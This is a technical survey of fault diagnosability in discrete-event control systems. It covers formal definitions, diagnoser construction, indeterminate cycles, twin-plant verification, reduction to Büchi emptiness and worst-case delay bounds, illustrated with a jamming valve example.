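# Fault diagnosability in discrete-event and hybrid control systems, and its extension to neural-network controllers

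## What does it mean for a fault to be diagnosable?

Fault diagnosis means working out, from a machine's measurements and commands, whether a part has broken and which one. A fault is any unwanted departure of a component from its intended behaviour, such as a valve that sticks, a pump that will not start, or a sensor frozen at zero. Most machines have fewer sensors than parts that can break, so an engineer or a monitoring program has to infer many faults from what the rest of the machine does next. A fault is diagnosable if, whenever it occurs, the observations that follow establish with certainty that it has occurred, and do so within a delay that the engineer can state in advance.

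Diagnosability is a property of a machine together with its sensors. If a faulty machine and a healthy one can produce the same sensor record forever, no program can tell them apart from that record, however much computing power it has. Control theorists developed the idea in the 1990s for *discrete-event systems*, which are described by discrete states and the events that move the system between them. Later researchers extended it to systems with clocks, random behaviour and continuous motion. Neural networks now serve as controllers, models of machines and fault detectors, and how much of the theory still holds for these uses is an open question.

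*On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the theory's origins in industry to two visits. In the summer of 1992, Feng Lin spent an extended period at Ford in Dearborn, Michigan, where engineers wanted to diagnose components such as the exhaust gas recirculation system while the car was running. In the academic year 1992–93, Kasim Sinnamohideen of Johnson Controls, which wanted to do the same for heating and ventilation equipment, took a sabbatical at the University of Michigan and worked with Stéphane Lafortune, Demosthenis Teneketzis and two doctoral students, Meera Sampath and Raja Sengupta. At the time, control engineers mostly diagnosed faults with detailed continuous models, and artificial-intelligence researchers with static qualitative ones. Sinnamohideen argued for models that were dynamic but coarse, in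 which a valve is open, closed or stuck. These would catch "sharp" faults and leave slow sensor drift to other methods. Lin's framework, published in 1994, treated a fault as a region of the state space, while the Michigan group treated it as an event in the 1995 definition that most later work uses.

### States, events and projection

A *state* describes the whole system at one moment, in as much or as little detail as the modeller chooses, such as "valve closed, pump off". An *event* is an instantaneous change, such as a command or a jam. An *automaton* combines states and events. Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, writes it as G = (X, Σ, δ, X₀), where X is a finite set of states, Σ is a finite set of events, and X₀ is the set of states in which the system may start. The transition rule δ lists, for each state and event, the states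 that may come next. A *string* is a finite sequence of events, and the *language* L(G) is the set of all strings the automaton can generate. The model records the order of events, such as a valve opening before water flows, but not the time between them.

A very small valve is enough to show how all this works. It starts in state 0, closed and healthy. The controller commands it to open, water begins to flow, and the controller commands it to close:

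0 –open→ 1 –flow→ 2 –close→ 0

In state 0 the valve can also jam shut. Call that event f. It leads to state 3, and from there the controller, which knows nothing of the jam, goes on issuing the same commands while no water moves:

3 –open→ 4 –close→ 3

An event is *observable* if a sensor reports it or a controller logs it, and *unobservable* otherwise. By convention, theorists treat faults as unobservable, because a fault that a sensor reports directly does not need to be inferred. Other events can be unobservable too, because a suitable sensor may be unavailable or too expensive (Zaytoon and Lafortune, 2013, *Overview of fault diagnosis methods for Discrete Event Systems*).

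*Projection* is the operation that erases the unobservable events from a string and leaves what an observer sees. Written P, it has a two-line definition. The empty string ε projects to itself, P(ε) = ε. Adding one more event σ to a string s gives P(sσ) = P(s)σ if σ is observable and P(sσ) = P(s) if it is not. Suppose the small valve goes through one healthy cycle, jams, and goes through one faulty cycle. The full string is

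open, flow, close, f, open, close

With a flow sensor the observer sees *open, flow, close, open, close*. Without one, the observer sees *open, close, open, close*.

Projection loses information, so different strings can produce the same observed record. The inverse projection of a record is the set of all such strings, and restricting it to strings the system can generate gives everything that might have happened. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) still starts from the same finite automaton, partition of events and projection.

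### Building the model from components

A real plant has too many combined states for anyone to draw its automaton by hand. *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) gives a procedure for building the automaton from small component models, and illustrates the procedure with a pump, a valve and a controller.

Each component has its own automaton, which includes any failures. The valve can be closed, open, stuck closed or stuck open. The pump can be off, on, failed off or failed on. The controller has four states and cycles through four commands: open the valve, start the pump, stop the pump, close the valve. The valve and pump failures are the only unobservable events.

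*Synchronous composition* then combines the component models into one. An event shared by two components can occur only when both are in a state that allows it, and both then make a transition together. An event that belongs to one component causes a transition in that component alone. So the command to open the valve causes a transition in both the controller and the valve, while a jam causes one only in the valve. A jammed valve still takes part in the open and close commands, but they leave its state unchanged. Three components with four states each give 64 combinations, and the procedure discards those the system can never reach.

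The composite still lacks the sensors. This plant has two, one for pressure at the pump and one for flow at the valve, and a table lists what they read in each reachable state. With a pump that never fails, it comes to this:

| Pump | Valve | Pressure | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | closed, open, stuck closed or stuck open | none | none |
| on | open | positive | yes |
| on | stuck open | positive | yes |
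| on | stuck closed | positive | none |

There is no row for a running pump and a normally closed valve, because the controller always opens the valve before it starts the pump.

Sensor readings describe states, but the theory works on events, so Sampath and colleagues convert the readings into events. They combine each command with the readings that hold just after it, so "start pump" becomes either "start pump, pressure, flow" or "start pump, pressure, no flow", which are different observable events. An unobservable event that leaves the readings unchanged stays as it is. They split one that does change the readings into two steps with a new state in between. The first step is the unobservable event itself, and the second is an observable change in the readings. For example, if an open valve jams shut while the pump is running, the model contains an unobservable jam followed by an observable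 change from flow to no flow. This keeps the fault separate from its symptom, which matters when several faults share one symptom.

The method treats a sensor that may fail as another component with a failed state. Sampath and colleagues do this in their model of a nitric acid cooling system, where a broken temperature sensor reads zero, just as a working one does when the temperature is on target. The model has six components, one of which represents outside disturbances. Composing them gives 368 states and 1,486 transitions, and adding the sensor readings raises this to 646 states and 1,764 transitions.

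Diagnosability is relative to such a model, so only the faults included in it can be diagnosable. Zaytoon and Lafortune call an exhaustive and correct model of faulty behaviour unrealistic for complex real systems. They add that reasoning from event sequences requires the monitor and the model to start at the same moment as the plant, which is not always easy to arrange.

### The definition

In their history, Lafortune and colleagues restate the 1995 definition in its original form. Let L be the language of the system. Engineers often do not care which exact failure event occurred, only what kind it was, so the definition first sorts the fault events into types, and Σ_fi is the set of fault events of type i. Write Ψ(Σ_fi) for the strings in L that end in a fault of type i, and L/s for the continuations of a string s, meaning everything the system can do after s. Then L is diagnosable if

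(∀i) (∃nᵢ ∈ ℕ) (∀s ∈ Ψ(Σ_fi)) (∀t ∈ L/s) [ ‖t‖ ≥ nᵢ ⇒ D ]

where ‖t‖ is the number of events in t, and the condition D is

every string ω in L with P(ω) = P(st) contains a fault of type i.

A system is diagnosable if each fault type i has a delay bound nᵢ. Once nᵢ further events have occurred after a fault of that type, every sequence of events the system could have produced that matches the record must include a fault of that type. The same bound must hold however the system reached the fault and whatever it does afterwards.

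For the small valve with its flow sensor, the only possible continuation after f is *open*, *close*, *open*, *close* and so on. After the first *open*, the valve could still be healthy and about to let water through. The next *close* proves the fault, because a healthy valve always produces *flow* between *open* and *close*. The fault is certain two events after the jam, so n = 2.

Without the flow sensor, the fault is not diagnosable. For any bound n, the jammed valve can run through k faulty cycles with 2k ≥ n, and the observer sees *open, close* k times. A healthy valve produces the same record after k normal cycles, and its string contains no f. Condition D therefore fails for every n.

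Lafortune and colleagues call diagnosability a strong notion because its definition has two universal quantifiers, one over the ways of reaching the fault and one over the continuations that follow. A single continuation in which the fault stays ambiguous forever violates the definition, which does not take probability into account, even if that continuation is very improbable.

Definitions of diagnosability differ in the order of their quantifiers. The 1995 version puts the bound on detection delay before the faulty string, so a single bound must hold for all occurrences of a given fault type. Yin puts it after, which allows each faulty run its own bound. The two versions are equivalent for finite automata because there are only finitely many pairs of states. If a faulty run and a normal run can share their observations for long enough, some pair repeats, and both runs can then repeat the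 same loop forever. Therefore, if delays grow without limit across occurrences, there is also an occurrence that never becomes certain.

Eventual and bounded diagnosability can differ outside finite automata. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) distinguish immediate, eventual and bounded diagnosability, and give an example of a system that is eventually but not boundedly diagnosable. An error-free run of this system outputs p forever. After an error, the system may output p for any number of steps before it switches permanently to r. Every error can therefore be detected eventually, but no fixed number of steps is enough to detect all of them. The example depends on the system description excluding faulty runs that output p forever, which the transitions of a finite automaton cannot do by themselves. Bounded diagnosability is the useful property for anyone who has to shut a plant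 down in time.

In a stricter variant, which Zaytoon and Lafortune call *n-diagnosability*, the fault must be diagnosed with certainty within a number n of observable events that is fixed in advance. The formula above counts all events, including hidden ones. If hidden events cannot continue indefinitely, only a limited number can occur between two observable events, so the choice of which events to count affects the size of the bound but not whether the fault is diagnosable.

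Whether a system is diagnosable can depend on how its faults are grouped into types. Zaytoon and Lafortune reproduce a five-state system with two faults, f₁ and f₂, in which a run containing both can look forever like a run containing only f₂. f₁ is therefore not diagnosable when the faults are separate types, but the system becomes diagnosable when they share one, because every explanation of the record then contains a fault of that type. A modeller can thus make a system diagnosable by accepting a less specific diagnosis, which loses nothing if the repair crew would replace the same part either way. The definition also doesn't require detecting each recurrence of a fault type separately, only establishing that a fault of that type has happened.

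### Two assumptions

The 1995 definition requires the system to be *live*, meaning that some event is possible in every state, and to contain no loop made up entirely of unobservable events.

Liveness prevents the definition from being satisfied vacuously. Suppose the jam also trips the controller, so that no event follows f. The clause "for every t with ‖t‖ ≥ 1" then has no continuations to apply to, so the formula is true. The fault would count as diagnosable although the observer has seen no sign of it. The observer cannot infer the fault from the silence either, because an untimed model sets no limit on how long the next event can take.

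As Zaytoon and Lafortune point out, a loop of unobservable events after a fault immediately violates diagnosability. Suppose the jammed valve rattles, and each rattle is an unobservable event that leaves it in state 3. Write the faulty string as s = s′f, where s′ contains no fault. However many rattles follow, the observer sees only P(s′), and the fault-free string s′ produces the same record. Zaytoon and Lafortune say the liveness assumption is easier to drop, because some technical changes to the definition cover systems that halt after a fault.

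Neither condition is essential to the concept. They remain in use mainly because many algorithms that check diagnosability depend on them. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) credits Franck Cassez and Stavros Tripakis with a 2008 check that needed neither, and observes that many later papers still assumed both. Researchers still disagree about which methods work without them. *A remark on diagnosability verification* (2026) disputes one paper's claim to have removed both conditions, arguing that the paper's method still depends on them. It also quotes a common fix for a system that halts, which is to add an unobservable self-loop to the dead state. This restores liveness but creates an endless unobservable loop, which the other condition forbids.

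### Observability, invertibility and prediction

Diagnosability is easy to confuse with observability, which has several meanings in control theory. In supervisory control theory, where a supervisor keeps a system within a specification by disabling events, observability requires that any two strings that look the same to the supervisor call for the same control action. In an older, looser sense, observability means that the system's state can be determined from its outputs. Yin calls one discrete version of this *detectability*, which holds if only one current state remains possible after enough observations.

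An observer can be certain that a fault has happened without knowing the system's current state. Zaytoon and Lafortune give a six-state automaton in which the observations c, a, a prove that the fault has occurred but leave open whether the system is now in state 5 or state 6. Even perfect knowledge of the physical state may not show whether a fault occurred, because a run with a fault and a run without one can end in the same state. Yin handles this second case by including the fault history in the state, which amounts to adding a flag that is set at the first fault and never cleared. The system is then diagnosable if, long enough after any fault, every state consistent with the observations has its flag set.

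Invertibility requires far more than diagnosability. *Invertibility of Discrete-Event Dynamic Systems* defines a system as invertible if an observer can reconstruct its entire event string from the output, perhaps with a finite delay. If the healthy small valve sometimes makes a harmless hidden click before the flow, an observer can never tell from the record whether it clicked, so the system is not invertible. With the flow sensor, the jam is still as diagnosable as it was without the click.

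A fault can be diagnosable without being predictable. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) gives the example of a small automaton in which no normal run can match a faulty one once the observer has seen three events. The fault is therefore diagnosable, but nothing beforehand allows anyone to predict it. In computer security, the aim is the reverse, to prevent detection. A system is *opaque* if an outsider can never be sure that a secret event or state has occurred, and Lafortune and colleagues describe opacity as a strong version of the lack of diagnosability.

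### Indicator events and I-diagnosability

Under the literal definition, some systems are not diagnosable for a reason that has little to do with their sensors. Sampath and colleagues describe a heating system whose controller can fail so that it no longer detects demand for heat and stops sending commands to the valve. If the valve then jams, the fault goes undetected because the controller never tells the valve to move. The valve fault is therefore not diagnosable, even though the flow sensor does not seem to be the cause.

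Their remedy, *I-diagnosability*, associates each fault with one or more observable *indicator events* that test the faulty component. For a valve stuck closed, the indicator is the command to open it, and for a valve stuck open, the command to close it. For a pump that has failed off, the indicator is the command to start it, and for one that has failed on, the command to stop it. The delay now starts at the first indicator after the fault instead of at the fault itself, and the condition does not apply to runs in which no indicator follows the fault. Every diagnosable system is also I-diagnosable, but the converse does not hold.

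The small valve example shows the difference between diagnosability and I-diagnosability if the controller can also idle. Suppose we add an observable event *wait* that loops at states 0 and 3. A jammed valve can then produce *wait, wait, wait* indefinitely, just as a healthy one can, so the jam is no longer diagnosable, even with a flow sensor. It is still I-diagnosable with *open* as the indicator, because the next event after the controller tries the valve reveals the jam.

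Some faults remain undiagnosable even with this relaxation. Sampath and colleagues model a pump, valve and controller with twelve states, assuming that the pump never fails. A valve stuck closed is detectable when the pump starts, because there is pressure but no flow. A valve stuck open is never detectable, even though the controller commands it to close in every cycle. The healthy system passes through four states per cycle and the system with the stuck-open valve passes through four others, but the commands and both sensor readings are the same at every step. This happens because the controller stops the pump before it closes the valve. By the time the valve should be shut, there is no pressure to drive water through it, so the flow sensor reads zero whether or not the valve has closed. If the controller closed the valve while the pump was still running, continued flow would reveal the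 fault.

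## How does a diagnoser infer a fault that no sensor reports?

A diagnoser works by elimination. After each observation, it lists every state the system could be in, marking each entry normal or faulty depending on whether the path to that state includes a fault. Later observations rule out some entries. Once only faulty entries remain, the fault is certain, even though no sensor reported it. The Michigan group introduced the diagnoser in 1995, along with a test that examines its loops to determine whether a system is diagnosable.

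### Building the diagnoser

Each state of the diagnoser is a list, formally a set of pairs (x, ℓ), where x is a state of the system and ℓ is a label, N for normal or F for faulty. The initial state is {(x₀, N)}, because the construction assumes that the system starts in a known state x₀ with no fault.

For each observable event σ that could come next, the construction then takes three steps:

1. From each pair (x, ℓ) on the current list, follow every sequence of unobservable events that could come before σ, and then σ itself, to a new state x′.
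2. Carry the label forward. F stays F. N becomes F if the sequence contains a fault, and otherwise stays N.
3. Merge the resulting pairs into one set, which is the next diagnoser state.

The same steps apply to every new set until no more appear. This has to happen eventually, because a finite system has only finitely many sets of labelled states. If there are several fault types, the label is the set of types that have occurred so far, and N stands for the empty set. Writing φ(u) for the fault types in an unobservable sequence u, the next diagnoser state is

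q′ = { (x′, ℓ ∪ φ(u)) : (x, ℓ) ∈ q, u ∈ Σᵤₒ*, x′ ∈ δ(x, uσ) }

where Σᵤₒ* is the set of all sequences of unobservable events.

Take the small valve with its flow sensor. The first list is {0N}, and the only event an observer can see next is *open*. A healthy valve goes from state 0 to state 1. The valve may also have jammed unnoticed before the command, in which case it went to state 3 and then, on *open*, to state 4. The next diagnoser state is therefore {1N, 4F}. The following event separates the two possibilities, since *flow* can occur only in state 1 and *close* only in state 4. The complete diagnoser has five states:

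| Diagnoser state | after *open* | after *flow* | after *close* |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0N} | {1N, 4F} | – | – |
| {1N, 4F} | – | {2N} | {3F} |
| {2N} | – | – | {0N} |
| {3F} | {4F} | – | – |
| {4F} | – | – | {3F} |

The diagnoser's labels describe the system as of the last observation. A valve in diagnoser state {0N} may jam just afterwards, but the diagnoser adds that possibility only at the next observation. The observer that Yin describes adds such hidden moves immediately, so with the same labels it would start at {0N, 3F}. Both confirm a fault at the same observation, because hidden moves can add only faulty entries to a list that is already all faulty, and any normal entry on the diagnoser's list is also on the observer's.

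### Certain, uncertain and ambiguous states

A diagnoser state is *fault-certain* if every pair in it carries the fault label F, and *fault-uncertain* if only some do. In the table, {3F} and {4F} are certain, {1N, 4F} is uncertain, and {0N} and {2N} contain no fault labels. Certainty is permanent because the construction never changes F back to N.

When there are several fault types, a diagnoser can be certain that one has occurred but uncertain about another. Rintanen's *Diagnosers and Diagnosability of Succinct Transition Systems* takes the diagnosis to be the intersection of all the labels on the list. If the list is {(6, {F₁}), (8, {F₁, F₂})}, the intersection is {F₁}, so a fault of type 1 has certainly occurred and one of type 2 may have.

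The original 1995 construction has a third label, A for *ambiguous*. Suppose that in the valve without a flow sensor, a jam clears by itself at the next *close* command, so that *close* leads from state 4 back to state 0. After *open, close*, the valve is in state 0 whether or not it jammed, so the list contains both 0N and 0F. The construction merges them into 0A. Kart (2014), in *Diagnosers for Discrete Event Systems*, points out that A does not distinguish "a fault or no fault" from "one fault type or another". Merging the entries loses some information, but none that the test for diagnosability requires.

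Ambiguity is worse for diagnosis than uncertainty. When the diagnoser's state is uncertain, the system would be in different states under the normal and faulty explanations, so its later behavior may differ. When the diagnoser's state is ambiguous, the system would be in the same state under both explanations, so any behavior that can follow one can also follow the other.

### Indeterminate cycles and the theorem

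Without the flow sensor, the ordinary valve has a smaller diagnoser. *Open* leads from {0N} to {1N, 4F} as before. *Close* is now possible for both the healthy and the faulty valve, because the healthy one first lets water through unobserved. It leads to {0N, 3F}, and the next *open* leads back to {1N, 4F}. State 2 no longer appears on any list, because the valve enters it through an unobservable event and leaves it at the next observation. From the first *open* onwards, the diagnoser alternates between two uncertain states forever.

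This loop is an *indeterminate cycle*, meaning a loop of uncertain diagnoser states that corresponds to two loops in the system, one through states labelled F and one through states labelled N. Here the faulty loop is 4 → 3 → 4 and the normal one is 1 → 2 → 0 → 1, and both produce *close, open* each time around.

A loop in the system may take several laps of the diagnoser's loop to complete. In one of Kart's examples, the faulty run alternates between states 3 and 4, while the normal run cycles through 5, 6, 8 and 9. The diagnoser's loop has two states, so the faulty run returns to its starting state after one lap and the normal run after two. The cycle is still indeterminate, because both runs can continue forever with the same observations.

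As Kart restates it, the 1995 theorem covers systems in which no run contains two faults of the same type. Such a system is diagnosable exactly when its diagnoser has no indeterminate cycle and no ambiguous state. If the construction keeps 0N and 0F as separate pairs, the second condition becomes a special case of the first. Suppose a faulty run and a normal run reach the same state. The faulty run cannot contain another fault of that type, so no such fault can occur from that state, and the normal run stays normal. The two runs can then continue identically forever, and in a finite system they eventually form a loop. Without the assumption, every continuation from the shared state might include a new fault, which would make the normal run faulty too and remove the ambiguity.

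One direction of the theorem follows from the same argument as for the valve without a flow sensor. If there is an indeterminate cycle, a faulty run and a normal run can produce the same record forever, so no bound on the diagnosis delay holds.

For the other direction, suppose the system is not diagnosable. Then for any bound, there is a faulty run that continues beyond it and a normal run with the same record. Since the system has no loops of unobservable events, a long enough continuation contains as many observations as the proof needs. After each observation, the diagnoser is in some state q, the faulty run in some state x and the normal run in some state y. Both (x, F) and (y, N) are on the list q, so q is uncertain. There are only finitely many triples (q, x, y), so one must repeat in a long enough pair of runs. Between its two occurrences, the diagnoser goes round a loop of uncertain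 states and both runs return to their earlier states, so the loop is an indeterminate cycle.

### Why a loop of uncertain states is not enough

Checking whether a fault is diagnosable requires examining the system as well as looking for uncertain loops in its diagnoser. Kart reproduces two systems from the original work that have identical diagnosers but differ in diagnosability. In both diagnosers, a single event α leads into a loop of uncertain states with the observations β, γ and δ. In the first system, the normal states 7, 11 and 12 form a loop, and so do the faulty states 3, 4 and 5. The cycle is therefore indeterminate, and the fault is not diagnosable. The second system has only one such loop, so its fault is diagnosable.

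A smaller pair shows how this can happen. A healthy motor ticks forever. After a hidden crack it ticks once more and then buzzes forever:

0 –tick→ 0, 0 –crack→ 1, 1 –tick→ 2, 2 –buzz→ 3, 3 –buzz→ 3

The diagnoser goes from {0N} to {0N, 2F} at the first tick and stays there at every further tick. Yet a crack can be diagnosed with certainty two events after it happens. After each tick, the entry 2F refers to a possible crack just before that tick. The next tick rules out that crack but makes a new one possible, so 2F stays on the list.

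If the cracked motor can tick any number of times before it buzzes, the model gains one transition, 2 –tick→ 2, but the diagnoser's lists and the arrows between them stay the same. The fault is no longer diagnosable, because this motor can crack and then tick forever. To tell the two motors apart, an analyst has to check in the system model whether the faulty states form a loop of their own.

The normal states in an uncertain loop of the diagnoser always form a loop in the system itself. An N label can come only from an earlier N label, so tracing a normal entry back through enough laps of the uncertain loop must eventually lead to a repeated normal state. Kart's explanation of the second system mistakenly gives the fault label to the surviving loop, which in the original example consists of the normal states 7, 11 and 12.

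A diagnoser is still useful if the system fails the test. As Kart observes, it detects occurrences of the fault that can be diagnosed, and it never raises a false alarm as long as the model is correct. But the engineer loses the guarantee that every fault will lead to an alarm. To make alarms easier to use, Kart adds an explicit failure event to the diagnoser, which occurs the first time the diagnoser enters a state in which the fault is certain. An operator can then wait for that event instead of inspecting the labels after every observation.

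Kart also builds a diagnoser for faults that do not consist of a single event. The engineer supplies an automaton of normal behaviour, and any departure from it counts as a fault. A machine that skips a step is therefore faulty even if each event is harmless in itself, as when it produces α, β, γ but the specification requires α, β, σ, γ. To label the faulty states, the construction combines the system model with the complement of the specification, an automaton that accepts whatever the specification excludes. The diagnoser then tracks sets of labelled states as before. Each specification covers one kind of fault, so an engineer runs several diagnosers in parallel to tell several kinds apart.

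### How large a diagnoser can become

The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of system states, n. With one fault type, there are 4ⁿ possible lists, because each state can be absent from a list or appear in it as normal, faulty, or both. The five-state valve has 1,024 possible lists, but its diagnoser with a flow sensor uses only five.

Rintanen proves that no construction can avoid this growth for every system. The proof uses a system in which a hidden event first selects one of k letters. The system then produces the k letters in turn, each either plain or with a hat. Either a hidden fault or a harmless hidden event follows, and then the selected letter appears again. It has the opposite form if there was a fault and the same form otherwise.

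The system has to store the form of only one letter. An observer cannot tell in advance which letter that will be, so a diagnoser has to store the forms of all k, which takes at least 2ᵏ states. That is 16 states for four letters and more than a million for twenty. Rintanen puts the worst case at 2ⁿ for a system of n states. In this example as described, however, n grows as k², so the example shows growth that is exponential in √n, which is slower than 2ⁿ but faster than any polynomial.

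Engineers often describe a large system by its variables instead of listing its states, and the diagnoser can then grow even faster relative to the description. With n two-valued variables, a system can have 2ⁿ states. Rintanen adapts the example so that the system produces 2ⁿ binary digits, has a hidden fault or a harmless hidden event, and then reveals the position and value of one digit. A wrong value means the fault occurred. The system's description grows only in proportion to n, but the smallest diagnoser has on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. For n = 5, the diagnoser must store 32 digits, which have more than four billion possible combinations.

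The cause is *determinization*, which converts a model in which one record can correspond to many states into a machine with exactly one state for each record. Cassez makes the same point and adds that checking diagnosability takes only polynomial time, so an engineer can learn whether a suitable diagnoser exists without building it.

Worst cases do not reveal how large diagnosers usually are. Clavijo (2014), in *Aspectos computacionais associados à implementação de algoritmos para sistemas a eventos discretos*, measured this on random automata, generating 10,000 for each combination of the number of states, the number of events and the number of unobservable events. The diagnosers were largest on average when only one event was unobservable. In that case their average size was roughly

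n^(0.77 ln k + 0.63)

for n states and k events. The exponent is about 2 for six events and 2.4 for ten. According to the fitted curves, a system with 20 states has an average diagnoser of about 470 states if there are six events and about 1,500 if there are ten, far below the million or so subsets that 20 states allow.

These averages are encouraging for small models, but the exponent increases with the number of events, so no single polynomial covers every case. Clavijo fitted the curves to systems of 3 to 20 states and checked them on systems of 32 and 64. The diagnoser sizes were approximately lognormal, with most diagnosers small and a few much larger than average. Random automata also lack the structure of real plant models, which engineers build from models of valves, pumps and controllers, so they cannot assume a particular plant will have a diagnoser of average size.

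### Tracking the state online

A monitoring program can store the system model and the current list, and compute the next list when an event arrives, without building the whole diagnoser. As Yin notes, each update takes polynomial time in the size of the system, while building the whole diagnoser may take exponential time. With one fault type, the list contains at most 2n pairs.

For the valve, the program's list after *open* is {1N, 4F}. If *close* arrives next, the program drops state 1, which does not allow that event, and follows state 4 to state 3, keeping the label F. The list is now {3F}, so the program reports the jam. It never has to consider {2N}, because this run does not reach it.

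An online tracker raises the same alarms as the complete diagnoser, at the same observations. The complete diagnoser needs only one table lookup per observation, but its table can be exponentially large. Rintanen notes that a diagnoser can be tiny if it does more computation per observation, but that this can be too slow for real-time use. For a plant described by variables, the tracker's list of states that fit the record may also be exponentially large in the number of variables.

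Tracking uses only the record that occurs, so it cannot show in advance that every fault will be detected. That depends on all the records the system could produce.

### Computing the worst-case delay

Rintanen shows that if a system with n states is diagnosable, a diagnoser can detect every fault within (n² − n)/2 observations.

As in the theorem's proof, we compare a faulty run with a normal run that has the same record, and note the pair of states after each observation. In a diagnosable system, no pair can occur twice. The two runs can also never be in the same state, because they could then continue identically. This leaves n² − n possible pairs. Rintanen halves this number by showing that the order of the states within a pair does not matter.

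For the five-state valve, the limit is 10 observations, but the actual delay is 2. Other systems come much closer to their limits. Rintanen describes a family of systems, due to Alban Grastien, whose delay with n states is (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 − 1. With eight states, the delay is 20 observations and the limit is 28. In the eight-state example, a faulty run and a normal run both produce *aaaaabaaaacaaadaaea* before they differ.

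Kart computes the exact worst-case detection delay for a given system from its diagnoser. The procedure finds each certain state that the diagnoser can enter from one that is not certain, then traces the observations backwards until it reaches a diagnoser state with only normal entries. It replays those observations forwards through the full system model, which includes the hidden events, and counts the events between the fault and its detection. The largest count is the worst-case delay.

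The valve's diagnoser starts in {0N} and reaches its first certain state, {3F}, after observing *open* and then *close*. The only faulty run with these observations is *f, open, close*, so the delay is two events, the same bound the definition gave.

One of Kart's examples has three such traces. In two of them, β, σ and γ follow the fault, so the delay is three events. In one of these two, α comes before the fault. In the third trace, α comes after the fault, along with β, σ and τ, so the delay is four events. The system's worst-case delay is therefore four events.

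The worst-case delay also depends on the sensors. Kart found that this system remains diagnosable with only two of its five observable events, and that its worst-case delay is still four events. In a second example, reducing the observable events from four to two also preserved diagnosability but raised the worst-case delay from three events to four.

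## How is diagnosability checked in advance, and at what cost?

A diagnoser can become exponentially large because it tracks every state that could explain the record. Showing that a fault is not diagnosable requires only one faulty run and one normal run that produce the same record forever. At any moment these two runs occupy one pair of states, and a system with n states has only n² pairs. A program can search all the pairs in polynomial time, and if it finds no two such runs, the fault is diagnosable.

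### The twin plant

Shengbing Jiang and colleagues published a polynomial-time check of this kind in 2001, and Tae-Sic Yoo and Stéphane Lafortune published a faster one in 2002. Both compare the model with a copy of itself, a structure that engineers call a *twin plant* or a *verifier*. Cassez, in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, uses a version in which the left copy is the whole system, with a flag that records whether a fault has occurred. The right copy is the system without its fault transitions, so it can only behave normally. The copies move by two rules:

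- An observable event occurs only if both copies allow it, and both then move together.
- An unobservable event moves one copy and leaves the other where it is.

The two copies produce the same record whatever path they take. The fault is undiagnosable if and only if they can reach a loop in which the left copy is already faulty and makes at least one move.

For the small valve without a flow sensor, the search finds such a loop almost at once. Each pair gives the left copy's state and then the right copy's:

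(0, 0) –f, left only→ (3, 0) –open→ (4, 1) –flow, right only→ (4, 2) –close→ (3, 0)

The last three moves return to (3, 0), so the copies can repeat them forever.

With a flow sensor, the search stops at (4, 1). There, the jammed valve can only produce *close* and the healthy one can only produce *flow*. Both events are now observable, so neither copy can move without the other. No faulty loop exists, so the jam is diagnosable.

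The test is correct for the same reason as the test on the diagnoser. If the fault is not diagnosable, some normal run matches a faulty run that continues for more than n² events after the fault. The copies must therefore repeat a pair of states, and the left copy moves between the repeats.

For a system as small as the valve without its flow sensor, the twin plant is larger than the diagnoser, with eight reachable pairs compared to three states. The twin plant's advantage appears in larger systems, because a system with n states has a twin plant of at most 2n² states, counting the flag. For a system with 20 states, that limit is 800, while there are 4²⁰ possible diagnoser lists, or about a trillion.

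The twin plant also distinguishes between the two cracked motors that share a diagnoser. The healthy motor only ticks, so the right copy stays in state 0. After a crack and one tick, the pair is (2, 0). If the cracked motor must then buzz, the healthy one cannot match the buzz, and the search ends. If it may keep ticking, both copies can tick at (2, 0) forever, and the crack is not diagnosable. The analyst no longer has to go back from the diagnoser to the system model to tell which case holds.

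### Keeping track of which copy moves

The early checks relied on the assumptions that the system never halts and has no loop of unobservable events. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* explains why they needed these assumptions. Jiang and colleagues synchronised only observable transitions, so a loop of unobservable events did not appear in their twin plant. Yoo and Lafortune included unobservable events but did not record which copy of the system had produced them. The 2008 check by Cassez and Tripakis needs neither assumption because it records which copy produced each unobservable event.

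Two changes to the valve with a flow sensor show why the record matters. In the first, the jammed valve can rattle silently, as in the earlier example. The left copy can then loop at (3, 0) while the right copy stands still, and the test correctly rejects the valve. In the second, a healthy valve can instead click silently any number of times in state 1. The right copy can then loop at (4, 1), but the jammed valve on the left does not move, and its next event is still *close*, which proves the jam. A test that counted every loop would wrongly reject this valve.

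### From diagnosability to Büchi emptiness

Cassez turns the search into a standard problem from software verification. A *Büchi automaton* is a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences and accepts a sequence if it can visit marked states infinitely often while reading it. Cassez builds one from the twin plant by adding a bit that is 1 if the left copy took part in the last move and 0 otherwise. A state is marked if the left copy is faulty and the bit is 1. The system is diagnosable exactly when this automaton accepts no sequence.

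In the loop for the valve without a flow sensor, the bit is 1 after *open* and *close* and 0 after the hidden *flow*. Each pass through the loop therefore visits marked states, so the automaton accepts the loop. In the clicking valve's loop, the bit is always 0, so the automaton does not accept it.

The automaton has at most 4n² states, and testing whether a Büchi automaton accepts anything takes time proportional to its size, so the whole check takes time quadratic in the size of the system. An engineer can run it with an existing model checker such as SPIN, which can start searching before it has built the whole product. If the fault is not diagnosable, the tool returns the confusing pair of runs as a counterexample, which shows what an extra sensor would have to distinguish. Cassez applies the same reduction to automata with clocks, where the check takes much more computation.

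The reduction requires that every faulty run can continue, so Cassez adds a silent loop to any state where the system halts. Cassez says this does not affect whether the system is diagnosable, but it can under the literal definition. That definition counts the jam that trips the controller as diagnosable only because nothing follows it. With the loop added, the check classifies this jam as not diagnosable, which is more useful to an engineer who sees only silence.

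### The 2n² bound and the exact delay

The Büchi automaton also gives a bound on how long detection can take. Each move of the left copy after a fault ends in a marked state. No marked state can repeat in a diagnosable system, because the automaton would then accept the resulting loop. Cassez concludes that a system with n states is diagnosable if and only if it is diagnosable within 2n² steps, counting both hidden and observable events.

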